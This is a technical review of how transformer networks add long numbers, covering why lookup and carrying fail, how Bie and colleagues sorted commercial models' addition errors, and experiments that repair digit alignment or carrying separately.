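| Typical errors | Highest two places | Adjacent digits | Single digits in any place |

In the layout that Jelassi and colleagues used, the matching digits of two numbers of equal length are a fixed distance apart. In a 20-digit field, that distance is 21 places, whether the numbers have 5 digits or 20. Each output place is also a fixed distance from its own column of the first operand, unless the sum gains an extra digit. This is close to the condition under which Han and colleagues prove that lookup by relative position carries over to longer inputs, although their theorem concerns single heads that attend only to earlier positions. The blanks already provided much of the alignment, so the remaining difficulties were carries and the ends of the numbers.

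Without such padding, relative position encodings can fail one digit past the training length. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, trained transformers on unpadded, reversed four-digit addition and tested them on five digits. An ordinary relative encoding failed, but their own encoding, RPE-Square, succeeded and was nearly perfect with longer training.

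RPE-Square compares two distances, each measured from a reference point that the network learns to use. In the reversed example, the network predicts the thousands digit at the token three places after the equals sign, and the second operand's thousands digit is four places after the plus sign. The two distances differ by one place in every column and at every length, so training on four digits already includes the difference needed for five. The carries were the same for both encodings, so the ordinary encoding must have failed because of the layout.

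Shintani tested layout more directly, by changing it without changing the sums. A small network with absolute positions was trained on all two-digit additions, written in the form 49+07=056, and got 92 percent of them right. When the same sums had an extra zero in front of every number, as in 049+007=0056, it got 0.08 percent right, even though all the numbers and carries had appeared in training. Networks with simplified versions of three encodings designed for arithmetic also stayed near zero, although two of them got more individual digits right.

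The order in which a network writes digits affects how hard the carries are. An encoder that produces all digits at once lacks the advantage of reversed order (lowest digit first), because it has to compute every carry within a fixed number of layers. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with standard order, the best network with FIRE became less accurate beyond 60 digits, which they attribute to carry propagation exceeding the model's capacity. Their conclusion that carries are not a major obstacle therefore applies to reversed order, and networks that write the highest digits first or all digits at once may still have trouble with carries.

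Architecture also determines which errors can occur. A decoder can stop too early, or carry a mistake forward because it reads its own earlier output. An encoder fills a fixed set of positions, so it can't stop early, but it can put a blank where a digit belongs.

The errors in the highest places may have more to do with finding the right digits than with carrying. Kruthoff trained small networks on three-digit sums and tested them on six-digit sums with zero-padded inputs. In one network, total accuracy fell from about 20 percent halfway through training to 2 percent at the end, as accuracy at the first position of the answer deteriorated. Over the same period, the network lost some of the attention patterns it had formed at positions outside its training data, which Kruthoff suggests might explain the poor accuracy. If the same thing happened in the encoders, errors could be concentrated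 at the left end of the answer even if their carrying rule was correct.

Once a network can identify columns reliably, it can extend both digit addition and carrying to longer numbers. Cho and colleagues gave matching digits the same position number and trained a one-layer network with two heads on sums of up to five digits. On six-digit sums, its attention showed two separate patterns, one for adding digits without carries and one for predicting the carries. The encoding in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* also aligns the digits of each number, and it allowed networks trained on 20 digits to add numbers with 100. Lee and colleagues used self-training instead of a special encoding, and extended reversed addition from 16 digits to 100 with nearly perfect accuracy and no change to the encoding or format.

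In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained networks on reversed addition with up to 16 digits, alongside two related tasks with up to 32: adding without carries and marking where carries occur. Some of the networks could then add numbers of up to 32 digits, although results varied considerably between training runs. Long carry-free sums helped more than long carry marking, and the two together helped most. Copying the first operand at the longer length did not help, so exposure to long inputs alone was not enough.

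The advantage of carry-free sums fits the view that finding the digits is the larger obstacle, but the comparison does not isolate that difficulty, because marking carries also requires the network to find both digits of every column. Carry-free sums may help more only because their output resembles that of ordinary addition, while carry marking outputs a string of zeros and ones.

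## Sorting the wrong answers of large commercial models

The training lengths of the small networks above were known, but nobody outside the companies that build commercial language models knows how long the sums in those models' training data were. A commercial model that fails on a 60-digit sum may have been trained on sums of that length. Its wrong answers can still be sorted by the kind of error they resemble, and *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie and colleagues at Google, does this with a set of automatic tests.

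### The sums and the grading

The researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They prompted each model to write only the sum. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code, and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, although models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

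A program removed the commas from each response and took as the answer the unbroken string of digits with the smallest edit distance to the correct sum. This is lenient in that, if the correct sum is 1234, a response that gives 1234 and then revises it to 9999 counts as correct. But 1 234, written with a space, counts as wrong.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason at length before they answer, but Bie and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed. Some errors in the final numbers may have arisen in reasoning that nobody saw.

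### Three tests, applied in order

The program first looked for runaway answers, those at least 50 percent longer than the correct sum. Some ran to thousands of digits.

Next came the offset test for misalignment. For operands A and B and an offset of k places, it uses the sum

offsetsum(A, B, k) = A × 10^max(0, k) + B × 10^max(0, −k)

A positive k appends k zeros to the first operand, and a negative k appends |k| zeros to the second. The program computed the resulting sum for every k from −10 to 10 except 0. An answer counts as misaligned if at least its first six digits match one of these 20 sums, unless the answer is a copy of A or B. Bie and colleagues chose six digits because a shorter match could be a coincidence and models tend to make further errors later in a long answer. A random answer would match one of 20 six-digit openings about 0.002 percent of the time.

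Their own example is 555555 + 123456, which is 679011:

| Offset k | Sum with one operand shifted | Opening that counts as misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 555555 + 12345600 = 12901155 | 129011 |
| −1 | 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 | 179011 |
| 1 | 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 | 567900 |
| 2 | 55555500 + 123456 = 55678956 | 556789 |

(The published table prints the shifted operand in the second row as 1243560, with two digits swapped, but the sum beside it is right for 1234560.)

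The last test looks for close-carry errors. The program pads the shorter of the two numbers, answer or correct sum, with zeros on the left, and compares them from the left, since that is the order in which the models write. It stops at the first wrong digit and checks the full sum of the column to the right of it. The answer passes as a close-carry error in two cases:

- The digit is too high by 1, and the full sum to its right is 9.
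- The digit is too low by 1, and the full sum to its right is 10.

Later digits play no part. An answer that fits none of the three tests goes into a class called "other".

Here is how the tests would sort some wrong answers to 347265 + 182536 = 529801 whose causes are known because earlier sections constructed them:

| Answer | Cause | First wrong digit | Full sum to its right | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
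| 3655186 | First operand one place left | – | – | Misalignment |
| 529701 | Missed carry out of the tens | 7 for 8 | 10 | Close carry |
| 529791 | Missed carry out of the units | 7 for 8 | 10 | Close carry |
| 532801 | Neighbour read in the thousands, misread digit sets the carry | 3 for 2 | 9 | Close carry |
| 522801 | The same misread, carry computed separately | 2 for 9 | 8 | Other |
| 529891 | Missed carry out of the units, but only for the tens digit | 9 for 0 | 11 | Other |
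| 365801 | A 2 lost from the second operand | 3 for 5 | 12 | Other |
| 52981 | The 0 left out of the answer | 0 (padding) for 5 | 12 | Other |

In the answer 529791, the error is in the units, where the full sum is 11 and the decision to carry is not borderline. The answer passes because the missing carry propagates through the tens. The answer 532801 also passes, although the network misread a digit and handled the carry correctly.

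### Which errors the models made

Misalignment and close carries together cover more than half of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors explained | Most common offset | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Both directions | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 |
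| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 |

Models with similar totals can make different kinds of errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Across all models, 8,081 wrong answers passed only the offset test and 9,347 passed only the close-carry test. Just 543 passed both, so the order of the tests makes little difference. The two kinds of error also tend to differ in edit distance.

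Bie and colleagues also recorded, for each wrong answer, how far off the first wrong digit was and what the column to its right added up to. The two combinations that define a close-carry error were much more common than any others. If the models lost and invented carries in random columns, only about 27 percent of carry errors on random digits would fit this definition: 17 percent because the faulty column adds up to 9 or 10, and 10 percent because the faulty carry runs on through a column with raw sum 9. The models evidently have particular trouble with borderline decisions. A noisy carry potential and a one-column lookahead, both described earlier, would each produce errors in such cases.

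### Offsets the size of a token

Except in GPT-5, nearly all misaligned answers had a positive offset, as if the model had moved the second operand to the right. Bie and colleagues suggest that people usually write the longer number first, so models may have learned to expect it. The most common offset was one digit in the models that read one digit per token and three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. In each case the displacement is one full token. (For Claude and Gemini, the researchers inferred the token length from the companies' token counters. Claude's count goes up by one for every three digits, rounded up, and Gemini's by one for every digit.)

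GPT-5's accuracy also varied with a period of three and was clearly higher at lengths divisible by three, especially for long numbers. Bie and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each model's misalignment rate to measure how strongly the rate repeated at each period. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all had a peak at a period of three, and the models with one-digit tokens did not. The researchers think misalignment is more likely when a number ends in a shorter, leftover token. They do not attribute it to long tokens in general, because the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

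Singh and Strouse had already found in 2024 that moving token boundaries affects the accuracy of addition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally group digits from the left, but commas, as in 8,302,080, make the groups start from the right. On seven- to nine-digit sums, with eight worked examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent.

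Spaces, dollar signs or hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places. Separators that grouped the digits from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces, which gave the model more tokens to compute with. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote the problem with commas, it did nearly as well as when the prompt contained them. Putting commas only in the answer helped less.

With commas, GPT-3.5 made a different kind of error. It missed only 25 of 1,300 sums, and in 24 of them it was off by one in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that receives the carry from the next token. Without commas, on sums whose answer was no longer than the longer operand, it missed 56 of 900, and 51 of those errors were of the same kind. When the digit groups lined up, almost all the errors therefore looked like carry errors between tokens. Sums with more carries were no harder, at least over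 the range that Singh and Strouse could measure.

GPT-5's period of three does not fully match the effect seen in GPT-3.5, where most errors occurred when an extra leading digit displaced the answer's token boundaries. When two random numbers of equal length are added, the answer gains a digit about 60 percent of the time, whether or not their length is divisible by three, so this displacement cannot produce the period by itself.

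The leftover tokens could explain the pattern, since they depend on the remainder when the number's length is divided by three. Commas in the answer could also explain it. If GPT-5 often wrote commas, the digits in its answers would be grouped from the right, while the operands' digits are grouped from the left, and the two groupings match only when the length is divisible by three. The grading program removed commas, and Bie and colleagues do not report how often the models used them.

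### Are the carry errors independent?

About one column in five holds a close carry. Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each of these wrong with the same probability p, independently of all the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

and the probability that the model gets exactly i close carries right before its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. With p = 4.5 percent, for example, a model would get half of all sums with 15 close carries right.

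They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and excluded every sum on which the model made any other kind of error. For each model they set p to match the observed error rate, then compared the position of the first error with the formula's prediction. Gemma 3 27B followed the formula closely, and the other models followed it less closely. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

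This is a fairly weak test because p comes from the error rate itself, which leaves only the shape of the curve to check. At p = 4.5 percent, the curve falls only from 4.5 percent at the first close carry to 2.4 percent at the fifteenth. A stronger test of independence would vary n and check whether accuracy falls as (1 − p)ⁿ, but the researchers kept n fixed. They also gave every close carry the same p, although Singh and Strouse's results suggest that in models with three-digit tokens, the risk is higher where the carry crosses from one token to another.

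A different account starts from the opposite assumption. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that errors within one answer are correlated, because the same slightly wrong attention weights are at work in every step. At each step, the model gives some attention to irrelevant digits, and the resulting disturbance grows with the length of the input. The model writes a wrong token when the disturbance crosses a threshold. If c is the length of the operands, their formula for accuracy amounts to

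P(correct) = P(Z₁² + … + Z_q² < q / (r c²))

where each Z is an independent standard normal variable, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. (An incomplete gamma function extends this to values of q that are not whole numbers.)

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on addition, all with reasoning switched on. The formula described Flash and DeepSeek R1 well. With the values fitted to DeepSeek R1 (r = 0.00389, q = 2.33), it predicts about 93 percent accuracy at 10 digits, 45 percent at 20 and 12 percent at 40. If every digit had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall much more slowly, from 93 percent at 10 digits to 87 at 20 and 76 at 40. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula based on this assumption fits their data poorly.

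The two findings could both be true. Bie and colleagues looked only at close carries and set aside sums with other errors, while Raju and Netrapalli marked whole answers right or wrong and did not sort the wrong ones. Carry errors could be independent while misalignments, which make an answer wrong from the first digits on, cause the steep fall.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fit the formula, since its accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it uses different methods at different lengths. When they made it split both numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them and then carry, its accuracy fell along the predicted curve. Most of the model's errors in the Google study were misalignments, so one of its usual methods may be bad at keeping columns aligned.

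### What passes the tests by mistake

A wrong digit chosen at random passes the close-carry test about 1.9 percent of the time. The column to its right must have a full sum of 9 or 10, which happens 19 percent of the time, and the digit must be off by one in the right direction, which happens about one time in ten.

Neighbour reads pass as close carries more often, as 532801 does in the table above. If the misread digit is random and also sets the carry, about 14 percent of visible misreads pass, mostly because they move a column's sum across the boundary between 9 and 10. The other 86 percent would be classed as "other", so the size of that category limits how many misreads could have been counted as close carries. For Claude Opus 4.1, 12.1 percent of errors were neither misalignments nor close carries. If all of these were neighbour reads, the misreads counted as close carries would make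 up only 2 percent of its errors. For Gemma 3 27B, with 44.4 percent unexplained, the limit is about 7 percent. These limits assume that the misread digit is unrelated to the right one. If a head fetched a blend of the right digit and its neighbours, it could miss by a small amount, and its errors could pass as close carries much more often.

The 543 answers that passed both tests also exceed the number expected by chance. They make up 6.3 percent of all answers that passed the offset test, three times the rate for a random wrong digit. Padding probably accounts for much of the excess. For example, if the model shifts the second operand to the right in 847265 + 182536 = 1029801, it writes 865518. This answer is one digit short, so the program compares a padding zero with the leading 1. The zero is too low by one and the column to its right adds up to exactly 10, so a plain misalignment also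 looks like a missed carry. About 10 percent of random sums have such a leading column. The program still classifies these answers correctly because it tests for misalignment first.

The offset test is less specific than its 0.002 percent suggests, because wrong answers are not random strings. Shifting an operand by k places leaves its first k digits with nothing to be added to them, so at offsets of 6 or more, the six-digit opening is usually the opening of one operand. In the running example, an offset of 6 gives 347265182536, so an answer of 3472651 would count as misaligned, although a model that started to copy the first operand and then made a mistake would write the same thing. The researchers excluded exact copies of an operand but not partial or faulty ones. Even at an offset of 3, only half of the six digits come from addition. The common offset of 1 provides better evidence because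 five of the six digits do.

A digit lost from an operand can also pass as a shift of the whole operand. Write each operand of the running example twice in a row, which gives

347265347265 + 182536182536 = 529801529801

Suppose the model drops the second 2 from the second operand. It gets 365518965801, whose first nine digits match the sum for an offset of 1. This is a position error by the definitions used here, yet it counts as a misalignment. Losing a token of three digits would likewise produce an offset of 3. The models' usual offsets are exactly one token, nearly always in the direction that a loss from the second operand would cause, so lost tokens are a serious possible cause. The end of the answer would help to distinguish the two errors, since a lost digit leaves the columns to its right correct (the answer above correctly ends in 801). Bie and colleagues checked only the beginning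 because longer matches are rare, but lost digits would also make them rare.

The offset test misses shifts that begin further along. If a model adds the first ten columns correctly and then slips by one place, its answer begins like the correct sum and matches none of the 20 shifted ones, so it is usually counted as "other". The same would usually happen to GPT-3.5's typical error in Singh and Strouse's experiments, a wrong fourth digit after three correct ones. The misalignment counts would therefore almost entirely omit the clearest known case of an error caused by token boundaries. It is unknown how many of GPT-5's unexplained errors, which make up 37.1 percent of its total, are of this type.

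### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have sorted the addition errors of models released in 2026 in this way. The evidence on newer models concerns accuracy, and mostly on other tasks. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, pooled 44 combinations of task and number format, from comparing decimals to arithmetic with fractions, and scored exact answers on shorter and longer numbers:

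| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Ni calls the longer numbers "out-of-domain", but the lengths of the numbers these models were trained on are unknown, as they are for their predecessors. Extended reasoning nearly removed the drop in Gemini 3, but used 21 times as many tokens per question.

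Ni also scored individual digits, and GPT-5.4 got 65.2 percent of them right on the longer numbers. If every digit in its fully correct answers counted as right, only about 42 percent of the digits in its wrong answers were right. A single carry error in a long sum would leave nearly every digit correct, so most of these failures must have been larger. They may not have been misalignments, though, because the figures combine addition with many other tasks, and one dropped digit can make many correct digits count as wrong in a digit-by-digit comparison.

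The best models now get short multiplications right. In an informal check updated in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) gave each model seven multiplications five times, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. No model had solved the largest one in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because JavaScript had rounded the expected value. Nine-digit numbers are also much shorter than those on which the models in the Google study made most of their errors.

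## Experiments that repair lookup or carrying separately

When a wrong answer could have several causes, researchers can test one by giving the network something it may lack, such as an easy way to find the right digits, and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. If the errors disappear, that lack was causing them, at least in that network.

A failed repair is harder to interpret. Suppose a network finds all the right digits in 10 percent of long sums and, independently, gets all the carries right in 50 percent, so it answers 5 percent correctly. Perfect lookup would raise its accuracy to 50 percent, but perfect carrying would raise it only to 10 percent. Someone who tried only the carry repair might conclude that the network rarely made carry errors, although half the sums contain one.

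In most of these experiments, researchers train a new network with the extra help instead of repairing the old one. The new network may have learned to carry well because the digits were easy to find, so its success does not prove that the old network could carry.

Repairs can also overlap. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained restricted transformers that a program can convert into readable Python code. On addition within the trained lengths, adding hints to the task raised the share of fully correct answers from 2.7 to 39.7 percent. Rebalancing the operand lengths in the training data then raised accuracy to 58.5 percent without hints and 65.2 percent with them, which reduced the gain from hints from 37 points to about 7.

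### Running parity with the bits made easy to find

The running-parity task that Ebrahimi and colleagues used comes close to isolating lookup. Given the bits 1011, the model writes 1101, where each output bit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The previous output is always nearby, and the rule for combining it with the next bit has only four cases, so only finding the next bit gets harder as the input gets longer.

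The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained language models of 350 to 560 million parameters, each with a different positional encoding, on strings of 10 to 20 bits, and tested them on strings of up to 60. In the ordinary layout, writing out the running parity helped one of the models, BLOOMZ-560M, hardly more than writing only the final answer. The researchers then placed each bit beside its output, so the bits 1 0 1 1 and their running parities 1 1 0 1 became 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1. A program inserted the bits and the model wrote the parities. With the same tokens in this new order, the model generalized perfectly.

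In another repair, the researchers left the bits in place, put a random English word in front of each one, and repeated the same words in the same order in front of the outputs. To find the third bit, the model can look for the third word and read what follows it. This also gave perfect accuracy up to 60 bits, with almost no difference between having the model write the words and having a program insert them. With the words, attention stayed on the right bit throughout a 40-bit string instead of scattering after the 20th output.

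Several weaker kinds of marker failed, which helps to explain why the random words worked:

| Marker | What it still provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same symbol before every bit | Extra tokens to compute with | Any way to tell bits apart |
| Different words in input and output | A unique label for each bit | A match between bit and output |
| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | A match | Uniqueness, since each colour marks several bits |
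| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | A unique match | Training on numbers above 20 |

One marker for every three bits worked about as well as one on every bit, but the benefit began to fade once markers were more than five bits apart. The models could evidently count a few places from a marker.

The markers did not help when the researchers trained BLOOMZ-560M from random weights, for twice as many passes through the data. The researchers suggest that a model must first find the matching word and then step to the token beside it, and that the second skill extends to longer inputs only because of pretraining on language. Pretraining cannot be necessary for every network, because index hints helped the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch. The random words may be harder to learn from scratch because they came from a much larger pool than the index hints, which came from a small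 ordered set.

For addition, the researchers fine-tuned BLOOMZ-560M on operands of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on up to 14. The model wrote the answer from the units up, then again in standard order. In 347265 + 182536 = 529801, the same word would come before each of the thousands digits, 7, 2 and 9. With these matching words, the model generalized to the longer sums, and padding the operands to equal length simplified the task further.

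The words contain no information about carries, so the model's own carrying must have been good enough for these sums. But the test included only 32 sums of each length. In 32 random 14-digit sums, only one or two carries would pass through two or more columns, which is too few to reveal a weakness in long carry chains.

### One position number for each column

Markers make the input longer. Position coupling, the method of Cho and colleagues, conveys the same information through the positional encoding by giving all digits in a column the same position number. The network writes the answer from the units up, with room for an extra leading digit. If the numbering happens to start at 6, the example becomes:

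| Column | First operand | Second operand | Answer | Position number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra digit | – | – | 0 | 5 |
| Hundred-thousands | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Tens | 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Units | 5 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

The plus and equals signs both get position number 12. To write the hundreds digit, the network starts from the tens digit it has just written, a 0 with number 10. One attention head fetches the operand digits with number 9, which are 2 and 5. Another fetches the three digits with number 10, which together determine the carry out of the tens. In every column and at every length, the digits to be added have a number one lower than the starting digit's, and the digits that determine the carry have the same number as the starting digit.

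Cho and colleagues proved that one layer with two heads is enough to add this way. If the network's vectors have d entries, with d at least 21, it can handle operands of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

With 31 entries, that is already 126 digits.

Abacus embeddings, from *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, work almost identically. The network reads and writes every number starting from the units, and digit positions are counted afresh in each number, with 1 for the units, 2 for the tens and so on. No padding is necessary. During training, both methods start the numbering at a random point so that even short sums train the vectors for high position numbers.

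| Method | Longest training operands | Longest sums with at least 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Position coupling, one layer | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| Position coupling, one layer | 20 digits | 135 digits |
| Position coupling, one layer | 30 digits | 200 digits (longest tested) |
| Abacus, looped network | 20 digits | 120 digits |

The scores for position coupling are medians over eight runs. Position coupling also worked well at 500 digits after training on up to 160. In the same comparison, networks with index hints reached no more than 50 digits after training on 30, and failed completely at 70 or more.

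Abacus stops at 120 digits because training never reaches a higher position number. If the random start is at most k and the training operands have at most n digits, the highest position number in training is k + n − 1. Here k was 101 and n was 20, which gives 120. With k = 175 and n = 40, the limit should have been 214, but the networks performed poorly on the highest position numbers, which training reaches only when the largest starts coincide with the longest operands.

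Cho and colleagues tested whether random starts alone could explain the success by giving networks ordinary consecutive positions with a random starting point. Training then adjusted all the position vectors, so this setup avoided the untrained vectors behind many of the failures in earlier sections. But the digits of a column no longer shared a vector, and the networks did not extend addition to much longer numbers.

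*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* reports a similar failure. The researchers shifted five-digit sums to the left by appending zeros, so that a network with absolute positions was trained on every place. The network got more than 99.9 percent of the shifted sums right but still failed on longer ones, and at ten digits most of its errors were in the units. In training, the places above the fifth contained nonzero digits only when the units were zero, so the network had learned a false connection between nonzero digits in those places and zeros in the units. Training every position is therefore not enough, because the network also needs information about which positions belong together.

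Carrying in standard order remains difficult even with shared positions. When Cho and colleagues left all the numbers unreversed, the one-layer networks became slightly less accurate even at trained lengths. Six-layer networks performed better on unreversed numbers, presumably because resolving a carry ahead of time takes more computation.

Later work mostly extends this method. A follow-up by the same group, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), handles more operands as well as longer ones. The network writes running totals, and a second set of position numbers marks which operand each digit belongs to. Ordinary transformers still have the original problem. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes them as struggling to extend even binary addition to longer numbers without explicit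 index hints.

### Errors that remain when the columns line up

A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings, trained on sums of up to 20 digits, correctly answered 92.9 percent of longer sums of up to 100 digits. Feeding the input in again at later layers and reusing the same layers in a loop raised this to 99.1 percent. These changes might help with carrying, because they let the network repeat a step, or equally with lookup, because feeding the input in again also restores the position information.

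The same researchers also tested alignment without arithmetic. The input was two strings of zeros with a single 1 in one of them, and the output had to be as long as the longer string, with the 1 in its original place. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100. Abacus embeddings worked on longer strings than the other encodings did, but accuracy was lower than in addition. Most of the errors were position errors, with one zero too many or too few. The researchers blame the need to write the same token many times, since other networks also had difficulty copying long runs. Random sums rarely contain such runs.

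*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry* describes encoder networks in which matching digits were a fixed distance apart. Trained on numbers of up to five digits, they generalized to much longer sums, with a gradual decline in accuracy. A sudden drop at 50 digits had a separate cause: the numbers then filled the whole field, and the network had never seen them without blanks in between. The remaining errors were in carrying. Accuracy fell steeply as carries had to pass through more columns whose digits summed to 9 before any carry was added. Long runs of consecutive columns that each produced a carry on their own made little difference.

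The researchers then partly repaired the carrying as well. They trained networks on 100,000 sums of up to five digits, with different mixtures of easy and hard carries, and tested them on 40-digit sums. Networks trained on more long carry chains did better, even on chains longer than any in training. An even mixture of random sums and sums chosen for their chain length worked best at most chain lengths. This is good evidence that one kind of network has two separate faults, because relative positions removed the lookup fault and extra training on chains reduced the carrying fault.

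### One fault behind another

Shintani studied a series of faults in a tiny one-layer transformer with 16-dimensional vectors. The first was the layout failure described earlier, in which accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 92 percent to 0.08 percent when every number had an extra leading zero.

Training on both layouts was the only effective repair. It raised accuracy on the three-digit layout to 44 percent but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59 percent. Simplified versions of position coupling, Abacus embeddings and the structural-symmetry encoding did not help. This does not contradict the successes above, because those networks trained on many lengths, while Shintani's trained on only one layout.

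Training on both layouts solved the layout problem, but the network got almost nothing right on sums with real hundreds digits. At this stage, it treated the hundreds place as a carry flag. For 265 + 536 = 801, such a network would write 101, because 65 + 36 = 101. This report classes this as a position error, since the answer is the same as if both operands had lost their hundreds digits.

To change this, Shintani took a network with simplified shared positions, already trained on both layouts, and added examples that taught the true role of the hundreds place. A control network got the same amount of extra training on sums it could already solve. The control still favored the flag digit, while the network with targeted examples came to favor the true digit. At that step, the share of its attention on the lower digits fell from 64–70 percent to 35–44 percent. The apparent misunderstanding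 of place value was therefore partly a lookup problem, because the network had been attending to the wrong columns.

Even so, the whole answer was rarely right. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the targeted examples raised the share with correct thousands and hundreds digits from 0.02 to 69 percent, but only 3.3 percent of answers were entirely correct. The tens and units were now the obstacle. Shintani compared four sets of further examples, equal in size, starting from one network with the carry-flag problem reduced:

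| Further training | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits together with correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The comparison suggests that the network had trouble attaching the right lower digits to upper digits it already had. The larger improvement, from about 3 percent to the control's 31 percent, came from other parts of the training.

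With a larger two-layer network, the sets ranked in the same order, and the best one gave between 72 and 75 percent accuracy. Among the network's wrong answers with correct upper digits, 95 to 97 percent were wrong only in the tens digit. Examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66 to 82 percent, and did better than the control in 9 of 10 paired runs.

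Shintani describes the remaining fault as a tens error whose sign depends on the carry. In the control networks, wrong tens digits averaged about 2.1 too low when the tens column sent no carry and 1.3 too high when it did. These averages come from sums without a carry into the thousands place, which were treated as a separate test. The signs don't show whether the wrong digits were random or came from missed and invented carries, because both would produce the same pattern. With random operands, the correct digit averages 6.1 in a column that sends no carry and 2.8 in one that does, so wrong digits chosen at random would average 1.8 too low in the first case and 1.9 too high in the second. Carry errors would average about 0.9 in the same directions, because a 9 that wrongly becomes a 0 counts as nine too low. Only the sizes of the individual errors could separate the two explanations.

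These later scores show which kind of practice removed which errors. They do not measure generalization from two-digit sums, because examples that teach the hundreds place must contain real hundreds digits.

### Repairing carries in Mistral-7B

Few experiments improve carrying without changing lookup. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports one possible example, in multiplication. A small transformer got 1 percent of products of two four-digit numbers right when it had to write the answer directly, and 89 percent with a space between the digits. The remaining errors were almost all off by one, as carry errors would be. But when the researchers transplanted internal activations between problems to locate the carry, their test could not distinguish the carry from the finished column result. Singh and Strouse also found that extra spaces did not improve GPT-3.5's addition.

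Wang and colleagues intervened in a model that had already finished training, which avoids the problem of comparing different networks. They studied Mistral-7B, which reads one digit per token and writes in standard order. By transplanting activations between sums, they found a few attention heads in the middle layers that pass carry information to the digit the model is about to write. They then either blocked the two most influential heads from attending to the column that decides the carry, or added 0.6 to the attention weight on it:

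| Where the carry comes from | Unchanged | Attention blocked | Attention increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next column | 99.2% | 34.8% | 98.1% |
| Through three columns of 9 | 30.0% | 24.5% | 41.8% |
| Through five columns of 9 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Through nine columns of 9 | 17.9% | 17.1% | 19.2% |

When the carry came from the next column, blocking the heads usually made the model write the digit it would have written without a carry. The heads therefore matter for carrying but not for adding the two digits. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layer left accuracy at 97 percent.

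Directing the model's attention to the deciding column improved accuracy a little on chains with three columns of 9 and hardly at all on chains with nine. Wang and colleagues conclude that too little attention to that column does not fully explain the errors on long chains. The information there may also be faulty, since the model must pair the column's digits in earlier layers, and later attention cannot correct a bad pairing.

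For random sums, they used a program that guided the model digit by digit. The program read the true operands and worked out whether a carry was due. If it was, the program increased attention to the column where the carry began, and otherwise it blocked attention to the column that might have suggested one. Accuracy rose at every length from 10 digits up:

| Digits | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
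|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.2% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the intervention | 72.5% | 38.2% | 14.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

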